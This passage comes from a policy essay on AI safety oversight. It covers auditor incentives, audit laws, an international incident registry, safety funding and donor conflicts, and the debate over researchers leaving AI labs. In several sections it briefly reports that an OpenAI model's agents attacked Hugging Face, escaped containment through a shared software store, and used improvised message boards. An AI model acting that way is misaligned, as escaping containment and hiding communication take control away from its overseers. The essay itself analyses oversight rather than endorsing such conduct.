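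A deeper problem is that AI safety is harder to measure than pollution. Two honest technicians who sample the same chimney on the same day should get similar numbers, and the law sets a limit. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it's very hard to ensure that results are informative much beyond the settings in which researchers test a model. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, said evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex. So two honest AI evaluators could disagree, and it would be unfair to penalize one because a recheck gave a different answer.

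A second team could instead recheck the analysis by reading a random sample of the 1,300 Hugging Face transcripts and comparing its interpretations with METR's. This would test whether METR's AI assistants had misled it, and no one would have to agree on a number for how dangerous the model is.

Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because a regulator read the audits and could punish the plants. Without such a regulator, an honest AI audit would inform the public but might change nothing inside the company. Still, the experiment is strong evidence against the common assumption that an auditor's reputation is enough to keep it honest. The plants hired their own auditors, so a reputation for leniency may have brought auditors more work.

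### Voluntary pledges and audit laws

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The companies choose the auditor, agree on its access and decide what to do about its findings. OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord, which is plausible because the accord commits companies to much less than Altman pledged. The accord still has some use, because a company that has signed publicly will find it embarrassing to have no evaluator at all, but it can avoid that embarrassment by hiring a lenient one.

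Laws can do more if they deal with the incentives. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model hurt someone, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. This would have given companies a strong reason to submit to outside scrutiny without the state having to employ the experts. But if developers can choose among competing certifiers and pay them, the certifiers are in the same position as Gujarat's auditors under the old system, and each certificate is worth more to the developer because it also protects against lawsuits. The attorney general's power to withdraw a licence would have to outweigh the certifiers' incentive to please developers.

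California's AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require anyone who carries out an AI audit under state law to enrol with a state agency first, and would give people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. This would make it easier to expose bad auditors, but it wouldn't create demand for audits by itself, and it wouldn't change how auditors are chosen and paid.

Illinois's SB 315 creates demand for outside audits by requiring frontier developers to have them. Pollution audits were also compulsory in Gujarat, yet most of the excess pollution went unreported. The effect of an audit law therefore depends especially on who selects the auditor, whether the auditor may publish over the company's objection, and what a regulator can do with a bad report.

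A law that is too strict could also do harm. Few organisations would qualify as auditors, so a company could wait months for an audit or hire an inexperienced firm to do a superficial one. Writing detailed test methods into law would be unwise while researchers are still working out how to test these systems. Rights of access and publication are better suited to legislation because they don't depend on which tests turn out to be best.

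### The scientists' call for an international body

State laws and national institutes cover only their own jurisdictions, but AI models are used across borders. In October 2026, Bengio, Hinton and 400 other scientists called for an international body that would set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents.

The registry would help investigators connect incidents across companies, which is hard to do from inside one company. OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded the question of whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a broader pattern, and METR mentions reports of similar improvised message boards among other companies' agents. Containment standards would also have been relevant, since the agents escaped through a shared software store that OpenAI hadn't designed to keep them apart.

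The EU's technology chief objects that the AI Act already covers rogue systems. This is partly right, because the Act gives European regulators authority over models on the European market. But OpenAI was testing an unreleased model in its own systems when the attack began, and a law aimed mainly at products on sale is poorly suited to catching such an attack early. Still, a duplicate set of rules would burden the companies, and Europe has an obvious interest in its own law becoming the standard.

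The American objection is harder to overcome. President Trump has said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant. His AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, which would create a similar record under American control. If this reporting system works, the United States will have less reason to join an international registry. If the task force keeps the reports secret, other countries will learn little about systems that could attack their networks.

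Britain's experience suggests that an international body could struggle to keep its access to AI companies. Britain's institute had money, skilled staff and a close alliance with the United States, but it lost access when Washington asked the companies to stop providing it. A new body without legal rights of entry would be in a weaker position. With such rights, it would hold information that many governments would like to steal, and the countries that host frontier developers would have to trust it with their companies' secrets. LeCun's worry about central control also applies, though a body that sets containment standards and records incidents would have far less power than one that builds or licenses AI.

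An incident registry is probably the easiest part to start with. Countries could agree on what counts as a serious incident and exchange reports without letting foreign inspectors into their data centres. They could also delay publication until companies had fixed the weaknesses. The registry would depend on companies reporting honestly, so it would work better if each country also had evaluators with a legal right to check.

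## Who pays, and how to limit a funder's influence

METR can refuse fees from AI companies because donors cover its costs, and LawZero doesn't need shareholders because donors and governments pay for its staff and compute. A small group of funders supports this kind of work, and several of them owe part of their wealth to the companies METR investigates.

### How much money there is

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the best count available, lists thirteen funders. Their AI safety grants total about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough, because some money is counted twice when one funder passes it to another, and the largest entry for 2026 covers catastrophic risks in general. The list also leaves out governments.

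Company spending is harder to establish. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale*, an unofficial wiki page, puts 2025 safety spending at $400–700 million by frontier developers, $100–200 million by governments and $50–100 million by dedicated academic programs. These are guesses, and the page's figure for philanthropy is well below what Manifund found for a single funder. But if the company figure is even roughly right, outside donors already spend about as much on safety work as the companies do, and the companies' bigger advantages are their models and compute.

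The field probably employs a few thousand people, though nobody has a reliable count of how many work outside the companies. The thirteen funders together have about 140 staff working on AI safety, while Anthropic alone has 5,300 employees.

Bengio says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million in US dollars to LawZero. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Dividing one by the other gives

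$200 million / $725 billion = 0.0276%, or about 0.03%

The two sums aren't directly comparable. The $725 billion is one year's capital spending, much of it on data centres that also run ordinary cloud services, while LawZero's money will pay for salaries and compute over several years. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't among the four companies, although they rent compute from some of them. It is fairer to compare LawZero's money with what AI developers spend on safety. If LawZero spent $50 million a year for four years, each year's spending would be 7–13% of the wiki's rough estimate of what all frontier developers spent on safety in 2025.

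### Donors

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million in 2025, or 72% of Manifund's total. It expected to allocate $1 billion in 2026, but its share would fall to 54% because other funders are growing even faster. Most of its money, and therefore much of the funding for safety work outside the companies, comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) names their foundation, Good Ventures, as the organization's largest funding partner.

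Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research. In September 2026 it also began looking for founders to start new safety organisations, published a list of the ones it would like to see, and offered from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Coefficient can shape the field without interfering with anyone's results, because a person planning a nonprofit can see which ideas it wants to fund.

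This money has paid for scrutiny of the companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) notes that Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient.

Jaan Tallinn gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its main round in 2026 recommended $63 million in grants, $34 million from Tallinn and $29 million from Moskovitz. Part-time recommenders assess the applications. Tallinn led an early investment round in Anthropic, and Liron Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, calls him one of the company's largest shareholders. Shapira was a recommender for the fund that year.

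Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave $10 million to academic safety research in 2025, and Manifund expects it to give $20 million in 2026. The foundation's other AI grants tend to support making AI more capable. The head of its safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, and by November Schmidt Sciences had not announced any winners from its three safety competitions that year.

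Donors can also influence what researchers say. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly withdrew a recommended grant because it found the recipient's public statements objectionable. The company that runs the fund's grant rounds says it doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Donors are free to choose whom they support, but a researcher with only one donor has to consider which opinions could cost them their income.

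### Governments and company pools

Governments usually attach national conditions to their funding. Canadian ministers expect LawZero to strengthen Canada. AI Forge, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, funds only American universities in its current round. Its awards are about $1.5 million and last one year, a short time for a research group that wants to hire permanent staff.

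Bengio says LawZero has a plan to secure billions more. Manifund's thirteen funders together expected to give less than $2 billion in 2026, so most of that money would have to come from governments or new AI fortunes.

Britain uses the companies' money without letting them choose the research. Its AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which had more than £27 million by February 2026 and made its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about 21% of the total, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business have also contributed. In Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI said its money would not influence selection and would only let the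 institute fund more projects it had already vetted.

OpenAI can still decline to contribute again. The project would then lose about a fifth of its money, but it would probably survive. The size of the grants is a more serious limit. Most are between £50,000 and £1 million, and a single frontier training run costs hundreds of times more.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association founded by leading AI companies, set up a privately managed pool called the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. Four AI companies and several philanthropists, including Tallinn, contributed a little over $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran the fund until the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum then took over. The fund named its last grantees in December 2025 and now seems to be winding down. The pool stayed small even though some of the world's richest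 companies backed it, and those companies' own association ended up deciding how to spend the remaining money.

Nvidia made a larger promise in October 2026, committing compute it valued at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Most of that value depends on the price Nvidia sets for its own chips, and researchers can't use compute to pay salaries.

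### Wealth from AI shares

The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI and may soon be the second-largest funder of safety work. It gave nothing for this work in 2025, but Manifund expects it to give $250 million in 2026. The money comes from the Foundation's AI resilience programme, which covers the safety of AI models but also defences against biological and cyber threats and AI's effect on young people. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the programme. There is no way to apply for a grant, and by 1 November the Foundation had not published a list of the $130 million in grants that it was finalising in June.

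A researcher who thinks OpenAI should stop training larger models would therefore have to hope for an offer of money from one of the company's founders. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation, a 10% fall in its share price would cost the OpenAI Foundation $13 billion, enough to fund safety grants of $250 million a year for 52 years.

Anthropic's listing could release much more money for charity. The company raised more than $107 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The estimates below come from KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* and from UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which repeats figures from TechCrunch.

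| Planned gift | Terms | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | 80% of their shares | $112bn |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares, rising if the price does | $80bn |
| Company match for staff gifts | Up to three shares for each share given | $53bn |
| Staff pledges | Shares for causes that employees choose | $23bn |

Most of this money will probably go to other causes, including global health. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers. But TechCrunch's interviews suggest staff gifts will lean towards AI safety and effective altruism. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody can force them to keep a pledge. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go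 public. If only 5% of that went to AI safety, the roughly $2 billion a year would be more than what the thirteen funders expected to give in 2026.

The estimates also depend on the share price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $97.17. The Public Benefit Fund holds about 850 million of them, so between the opening and the close it lost $12 billion on paper, more than six times what the thirteen funders planned to give all year.

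In *The Flood*, the policy writer Anton Leicht worries that the new money will go to the few AI safety groups in Washington, most of which use similar tactics, and that they will get more than they can use well. He expects narrow, visible spending to galvanise opponents. If so, an organisation funded mainly by Anthropic's staff could lose credibility in Congress even if the donors never tried to influence it.

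### The conflict, and whether selling solves it

Suppose a nonprofit with annual costs of $10 million receives $50 million in Anthropic shares. It then recommends a long pause in training, governments adopt the recommendation, and the shares fall by 40%. The nonprofit may still give honest advice, but in this case doing so costs it $20 million, enough to fund two years of its work.

The nonprofit can avoid this loss by selling the shares on the day it receives them. But suppose the donor planned to give the same number of shares in each of the next nine years. At the new price, those later gifts are worth $270 million instead of $450 million. The pause costs the nonprofit $200 million in all, and selling the first gift saves only $20 million of that.

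So the donor's own sale is the one that matters. An Anthropic employee who sells all their shares after the restrictions end, and keeps the money in cash for future gifts, can support a pause without reducing those gifts. Many won't want to sell. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy will also expect the shares to rise, and may feel that selling early takes money from the causes they care about. A donor who moves the money into a broad stock market fund would still own shares in some AI companies.

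In early 2025, Tuna and Moskovitz also moved their Anthropic stake, later worth about $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", as Tuna put it in Forbes India's *Change agents*. They plan to put any large return into philanthropy. This keeps them from profiting personally, but their giving will still grow if Anthropic does.

Coefficient went further in October 2026. It said that by default it and Good Ventures will give all their shares from future AI and biosecurity investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys mosquito nets. The Foundation announced the arrangement in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The Foundation doesn't advise anyone on AI, so it can hold AI shares without a conflict, and Coefficient's budget won't depend on these companies' success. The commitment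 doesn't affect the older Anthropic stake.

It is unclear how much donors' shareholdings affect their decisions. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits on AI training, committees that could veto a model's release, and off switches, all of which could make his Anthropic shares less valuable. His record is good evidence that an investor can fund work against their own financial interest, but nobody else can see which projects investors decided not to fund.

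A slowdown also doesn't always hurt shareholders. A rule that hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic could raise Anthropic's share price, and in Gan's model three racing labs all do better under a common limit. The conflict of interest is greatest when a grantee has to evaluate an AI model from a company whose shares the donor owns.

Future funding also depends on whether AI companies stay valuable. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose most of their value or revenue, perhaps 80%, within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes also depend heavily on AI. Another commenter replied that safety funding might matter less after a crash, presumably because AI would advance more slowly. That is plausible if the crash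 comes because AI has disappointed its customers. But if share prices fell because a model had caused a disaster, safety researchers would lose their funding just when governments most needed their advice.

### Two calls for bigger budgets

In May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and 23 other researchers published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. They asked large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

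The companies appear to spend far less than a third of their research budgets. Even the top of the wiki's range, $700 million, would be a third of only $2.1 billion, which would cover about two weeks of Anthropic's cloud computing contracts at $45–64 billion a year. Much of that computing will serve customers, but the frontier developers' combined research budgets must still be many times $2.1 billion.

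No frontier developer is known to have adopted the target, and a company could easily claim to meet it by counting work that also pleases customers, such as training a chatbot to refuse rude requests or making a coding agent more reliable. Under the proposal, each company would also control its own third, so none of that work would be independent.

Four months later, leading AI scientists who met in Venice proposed a more independent arrangement, according to *AI could soon be beyond our control* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). Under their proposal, governments, philanthropists and corporations would pay into a series of global AI safety and verification funds, which would sponsor independent research. Verification here means checking that countries and developers keep to agreed limits, which an international treaty would need.

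Nothing on that scale has followed. The Alignment Project is the nearest equivalent, since it combines all three sources of money and supports research in several countries. But one government's institute runs it, it focuses on alignment rather than verification, and its £27 million is less than Tallinn and Moskovitz gave through a single round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The scientists left open the hard question of how to stop the largest contributor from steering the funds.

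### Safeguards against a dominant funder

An endowment is the most complete protection against a donor who changes their mind, because the money has already arrived, but it is very expensive. An organisation that spends $10 million a year and draws 4% of its endowment annually needs $250 million. If it plans to close after ten years and earns 4% a year on its savings, it needs only about $81 million. People who think AI could become dangerous within a few years will often prefer the shorter plan, or will want to spend the money immediately. An endowment invested in AI shares also leaves the organisation dependent on the price of those shares.

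Multi-year grants cost the donor less and give staff some security. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million in September 2026 for a fund that will spend it over three to seven years. A researcher in the first year of a five-year grant can publish an unwelcome result without risking next year's salary, but by the fourth year they will be thinking about renewal. Organisations can reduce this pressure by having their large grants end in different years.

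Some organisations limit how much they take from one donor. GiveWell (2017), which recommends charities, caps support from Coefficient and Good Ventures at 20% of its operating expenses. The cap doesn't cover money that GiveWell passes on to others, and in July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. The cap makes the people who write the recommendations less dependent on these funders for their salaries, but they may still worry about losing most of the money they distribute.

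Astralis, a British and Swedish foundation, draws on more than a dozen donors and says no single one dominates. It also refuses money from governments, major AI companies and the companies' employees, which rules out the new Anthropic fortunes entirely. It has still grown quickly, raising more than $60 million in 2026 by August.

A cap that works for one foundation would cost the whole field a lot of funding unless there were enough other donors. Manifund estimates that donors other than Coefficient will give about $850 million in 2026. If every grantee took at most 20% of its money from Coefficient, Coefficient could place only about $213 million of its $1 billion, and total funding would fall from $1.85 billion to about $1.1 billion.

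Pools weaken the connection between a donor and a grantee. In a fully blind pool, donors would have no say over the grants and grantees would not know who had paid for them. OpenAI has no say over the Alignment Project's grants, but its contribution is public. On Lightcone Commons, a platform that started in July 2026, each funder sets how much it would value each additional dollar to each applicant, and the funders then take turns giving to the best remaining option (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, 2026). They can follow shared evaluators or their own judgement. An applicant that one donor dislikes can still get money from another, but the donors know whom they are funding.

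A levy would force the companies to pay. A charge of 0.1% on the four technology companies' planned investment in 2026 would raise $725 million, more than Manifund's thirteen funders gave in 2025. The levy could also fund the central pool that would pay auditors. The companies couldn't punish a critical report by withholding payment, but they could lobby to lower the rate. The government that collects the levy would also have to give up control over who receives the money, or researchers would still depend on one dominant funder.

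A levy set as a percentage of investment has another weakness. If a slowdown halved investment, it would also halve the levy, so the researchers would again lose money when governments took their advice. Lawmakers could avoid this by fixing the total in advance and dividing it among the companies by size.

### When a 60% donor leaves

Safety organisations have lost a major donor before. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* describes how the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 removed a large source of planned funding. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's main backers.

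A hypothetical nonprofit raises and spends $10 million a year, with $6 million coming from one donor and $1 million from each of four others. It keeps six months of spending, or $5 million, in reserve. If the large donor leaves, income falls to $4 million. If the nonprofit still keeps all its staff, it loses $6 million a year and its reserve lasts 10 months.

The table compares this with three other arrangements. In the second row, the large donor has signed a grant with two years left and honours it. In the third, the nonprofit has spent only $8 million a year for three years and added the remaining $6 million to its reserve. In the fourth, it has capped every donor at 20%, so it accepts $1 million from the large donor and spends $5 million a year. The last column assumes that the other four donors hold AI shares and halve their gifts in a crash at the same time.

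| Arrangement | Yearly spending | Reserve | Time before cuts | Time if the other donors halve their gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly grants, all spent | $10m | $5m | 10 months | 7–8 months |
| Two years left on the large grant | $10m | $5m | 34 months | 25–26 months |
| $2m a year saved for three years | $8m | $10m | 30 months | 20 months |
| 20% cap on every donor | $5m | $2.5m | 30 months | 10 months |

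Saving gives the nonprofit as much time as the cap does and lets it do 60% more work in the meantime. The cap makes the loss smaller only by keeping the nonprofit small from the start. It doesn't protect any income, because all four arrangements leave the nonprofit with the same $4 million a year once the donor has gone.

The cap's main advantage is that it weakens a donor's threat to leave. A director whose largest donor provides 20% of the budget can publish a report that the donor hates and accept the loss of funding. If one donor provides 60%, the director knows that the same report could eventually lead to more than half the staff losing their jobs. Savings would give that director time to find new donors, but the donor could still make the threat.

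In a crash, the cap protects a nonprofit much less than saving does, because five donors who all own AI shares can run short of money at the same time. A nonprofit that wants several donors for protection should therefore ask what they own and look for some whose wealth comes from outside AI.

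## Whether safety researchers should leave the companies

Growing funding for AI safety can pay for more researchers outside the companies, but many of the people with the most relevant experience still work inside them. Bengio's letter of October 2026 asked those people to leave.

### Bengio's appeal

Bengio begins the letter by admitting that he played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning. He says he isn't judging people who stay, and he concedes that having more information and resources could help them do some good. He asks them to consider honestly whether they want to be part of an effort that may be pushing humanity towards catastrophe.

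Bengio had recently briefed the UN Security Council alongside Altman and Amodei, and found their speeches very similar to his own. Yet in his view their companies had given safety research a lower priority and kept up a relentless pace towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors. He accepts that shareholders, profits and competitors constrain the chief executives, but he rejects the argument that the United States must reach it before China, and each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally. He thinks the evidence shows that neither country, nor any of the companies, is ready to build such AI safely.

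Bengio has an interest in persuading people to leave, since LawZero is hiring. The people he is addressing have a financial reason to stay, because they could lose a high salary and valuable shares. His warning about motivated reasoning applies to any of them who estimate how much good they do by staying.

### Who left, and why

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. According to Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*, he said that Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives by building systems that could improve themselves. He had noticed that he now did little programming himself because AI systems did so much of the work of building the next model. Bengio's letter quotes Coxon's explanation that colleagues stayed because they had accepted that the race was happening and concentrated on making their own part of it as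 safe as possible. Mowshowitz noted that Coxon later pledged to donate his equity.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but he did not resign. Mint also quotes a sceptic, Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit. Masad doubts that self-improving AI will advance suddenly, because he expects bottlenecks that will take years to solve. If he is right, safety researchers have more time to decide whether to leave.

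Joe Benton had already left Anthropic's safety team when Coxon resigned, and published his reasons two days after Coxon's statement appeared in *Time*. Benton describes former colleagues who are terrified of the systems they are building and feel trapped, because they may take part in enormous harm if they continue but may be replaced by less conscientious people if they stop. He thinks even holding progress at its current pace would help, and that engineers could build the tools to do it. He chose METR because he doubts that governments will act while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening inside them. He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, and to report near misses as well as accidents.

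Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic at about the same time and published an open letter to his former colleagues on 1 December. IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, relaying a Business Insider report, says he left partly because he was no longer sure that Anthropic's existence made the world better. He thinks Anthropic keeps advancing the frontier largely because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead, and he worries that this gives it a reason to assume the worst about its rivals, especially OpenAI. Amodei has long argued that a safety-minded leader can set an example for the industry. Zarkesh replies that it's hard to lead by example after alienating the people you hoped to influence. He still praises Anthropic's research, its work on regulation and the sacrifices it has made for safety. He advises his former colleagues to get out and talk to people elsewhere in the industry.

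Some arguments for leaving don't depend on a fear of extinction. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, worries mainly about more ordinary harms, according to Mowshowitz. He resigned because he thought the company's safety culture was broken, and argued that people need to look beyond specific rules or new laws to the culture of the companies. Mowshowitz adds that people determined to get around a rule will usually find a way.

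### Alexander's case against unilateral departures

Scott Alexander's *Against SURA*, published that October, is the best-known argument against this kind of exit. SURA is his name for the position "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", which holds that a company or country worried about catastrophe should stop even if its rivals continue, and that worried employees should quit. In the version he attacks, this applies both to employees who work on safety and to those who make models more capable, even if their company is better than its competitors.

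Alexander wants a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it probably won't happen. He therefore thinks people should also prepare for Plan C, in which the outcome depends on how well the leading companies handle very dangerous AI without a global pause. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) describes how Plan C would work. Companies that take alignment seriously first build as large a lead as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously powerful, they pause together and use their lead to make one system as safe as possible. They release it just before less careful companies catch up.

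Such a lead is useful only if the company is still full of people who care about safety. If they leave, the company may fall behind, or stay ahead with fewer people who would object to a reckless release. Bengio's appeal makes this worse because the people most likely to answer it are the ones Alexander most wants to keep. If 20 of a team's 100 members would resist a dangerous release and half of those 20 quit, 10 of the remaining 90 would resist, or 11% instead of 20%. The share would recover only if the replacements were at least as willing to object as the people who left.

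How much this matters depends on the odds of surviving without a pause. Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which Alexander puts the overall chance of disaster at 25%. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a global pause, and the chance of avoiding disaster is 95% with a pause and 70% without one. These figures are invented, but they add up to his overall estimate:

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%

If the chance of avoiding disaster without a pause is 70%, a wave of resignations that made a pause one percentage point more likely would raise the overall chance of avoiding disaster by 0.25 points. The resignations would be worthwhile only if they lowered the chance without a pause by less than about 0.3 points. Someone who puts that chance at 10% would accept a reduction of up to 1.1 points, because a pause would improve the odds much more. Two people can therefore agree about what the resignations would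 do and still disagree about whether they are a good idea, because they have different estimates of the odds without a pause.

### Replies to Alexander

Mowshowitz agrees that a pause may never come, and that much of the hope would then lie in Plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks society can prepare for both plans without every person or group doing so. Plan C would suffer if every safety-minded employee left, but he doesn't think the same of a few more departures. He expects reasonable forms of protest to help both plans on balance, though he isn't certain about Plan C. He also thinks resignations obviously raise awareness, so the useful question is how much they raise it and what is lost in exchange.

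Plan C may be much less promising than Alexander believes. In the same exchange, he gave a very well-executed version at least a 90% chance of working, but Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought it was wild to expect a company to solve alignment alone with a lead of six to twelve months. Mowshowitz thinks it might be possible to patch together enough safeguards for AI to take over the research, but he doubts the companies are run well enough to do it.

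Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, grants that the plan makes sense from the point of view of the people who would carry it out. He objects that every developer, including those who are wrong, can think of itself as the good one and race for that reason. He borrows a test from Alexander's older essays, which favoured methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Racing ahead fails this test, unlike logical argument. Zarkesh gives an insider's account of the same habit of thought at Anthropic.

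Alexander answered Buterin with analogies, which Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026) quotes and disputes. Alexander hates war, but would not tell good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He thinks both American parties include many bad people, but would not ask Democratic candidates to drop out and let Republicans win. He says that failing to reach a fair agreement, after trying, doesn't mean the better side should surrender. Pace instead compares the situation to one in which a group plans to overthrow Mexico's government and a second group races to do it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. He thinks the government should arrest both groups.

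The two sets of analogies differ in whether the better side adds to the danger. Another soldier in Ukraine's army doesn't raise the chance that everyone on both sides dies, but another company capable of building superintelligence adds another place where an accident could happen and pushes the others to hurry. Alexander's analogies therefore fit someone who works only on safety fairly well, but they fit someone who makes the models more capable much less well.

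Geoffrey Irving, a well-known safety researcher whom the UK's AI Security Institute recruited, thinks Alexander argued against too weak a version of a pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one company stop its capability research on its own terms, move the researchers to alignment or product work, and resume if no other company follows. This avoids most of Alexander's objection, since the company doesn't leave the race permanently or lose its staff. Irving admits that someone at the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether rivals were really pausing, and companies rarely base large decisions on such evidence.

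### When leaving helps

The effect of one departure depends on four quantities, all measured by how much they lower catastrophic risk:

- I is what the researcher contributes inside the company.
- R is what a replacement would contribute in the same job.
- O is what the researcher would contribute outside.
- W is the extra effect of the public warning that a resignation sends.

Leaving costs the company's safety work I − R, because the replacement makes up part of the loss. It helps overall if

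O + W > I − R

Suppose a researcher contributes 10 units of value inside a company and would contribute 4 outside it, and nobody notices the resignation. Leaving then does more good than staying only if the replacement contributes more than 6. With a replacement who contributes 7, leaving produces a net gain of 1, and with one who contributes 2, it produces a net loss of 4.

| Situation | I | R | O | W | Effect of leaving |
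|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good replacement | 10 | 7 | 4 | 0 | +1 |
| Poor replacement | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Poor replacement, influential warning | 10 | 2 | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Poor replacement, much better job outside | 10 | 2 | 9 | 0 | +1 |

In this calculation, a good replacement is a reason for a safety researcher to leave, because the company will lose little, though people who say "someone else will do it anyway" usually mean it as a reason to stay. For someone who speeds up dangerous capabilities, a faster or less careful replacement is a reason to stay. Suppose that person contributes −5. Before counting anything they do afterwards, leaving gains 1 if the replacement would contribute −4, but loses 2 if the replacement would contribute −7. But Mowshowitz rejects the idea that it's fine to do something wrong because someone else would do it, and a person who agrees with him may refuse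 the job whatever the result of the calculation.

The effect of leaving also depends on where the replacement comes from. If the company hires someone who was contributing 4 at an outside nonprofit, safety work as a whole gains only 3 from the hire. The two people have in effect swapped jobs, and in the first row, where the replacement is good, leaving produces a loss of 3 instead of a gain of 1. An appeal to leave therefore works better if outside organisations can keep the people they already have.

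Bengio is asking a whole group to leave, and the effect of each departure depends on how many others leave. Suppose the first replacement contributes 7 points and each later one contributes half a point less than the one before, because the company hires the best candidates first. If the resignations don't serve as warnings, the first gains 1 point, the second gains 0.5, the third makes no difference, and each one after that does harm. If every resignation also serves as a warning worth 3 points, the first eight all help. Later warnings will probably be worth less, though. Robinson admitted in his own statement that blowing the whistle on OpenAI had become a cliché.

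Coxon's warning was probably worth a lot. Mowshowitz credits it with prompting many other people to speak out, and days later Amodei published his call to pace the frontier. The attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed people by then, so nobody can say how much of this was due to Coxon's resignation. W should include only what a warning gains from the resignation itself, since Hubinger's statement received a great deal of attention while he kept his job.

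Nobody can measure any of these quantities well, and the person deciding is poorly placed to judge R, because a researcher who has spent years on a problem will tend to think a replacement would do the work badly. Asking a former colleague who has nothing to gain would help a little.

### What outsiders can study without the companies

Most arguments for staying assume that O is small because a researcher who leaves loses access to the best models. How much that loss matters depends on the research. Many developers publish their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), so anyone with suitable computers can run, inspect and retrain those models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best of these models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

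| Research question | Can outsiders study it on public weights? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| How does a model represent a lie internally? | Yes | The strongest models may differ |
| Does a new training method reduce cheating? | Yes, on smaller models | The result may not hold at full scale |
| Does a guardrail catch harmful plans? | Mostly | The most capable agents are closed |
| Why did a company's training run produce cheating? | No | The company holds the tasks, rewards and records |
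| Is an unreleased model dangerous? | No | The company holds the model |
| Does a company keep its safety commitments? | No | The evidence is in internal records |

For the first kind of research, public weights are better than ordinary customer access to a closed model. A customer can only send text to the model and read the reply, while a researcher with the weights can switch off individual signals and see what changes. LawZero's experiment on whether models notice such interference required access to the weights, and used models with at most 32 billion parameters. Even a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits in the combined memory of one or two servers with eight high-end chips each, and a university can afford those. Retraining a model of that size takes several times as much memory, and training it from scratch is far beyond a university's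 budget.

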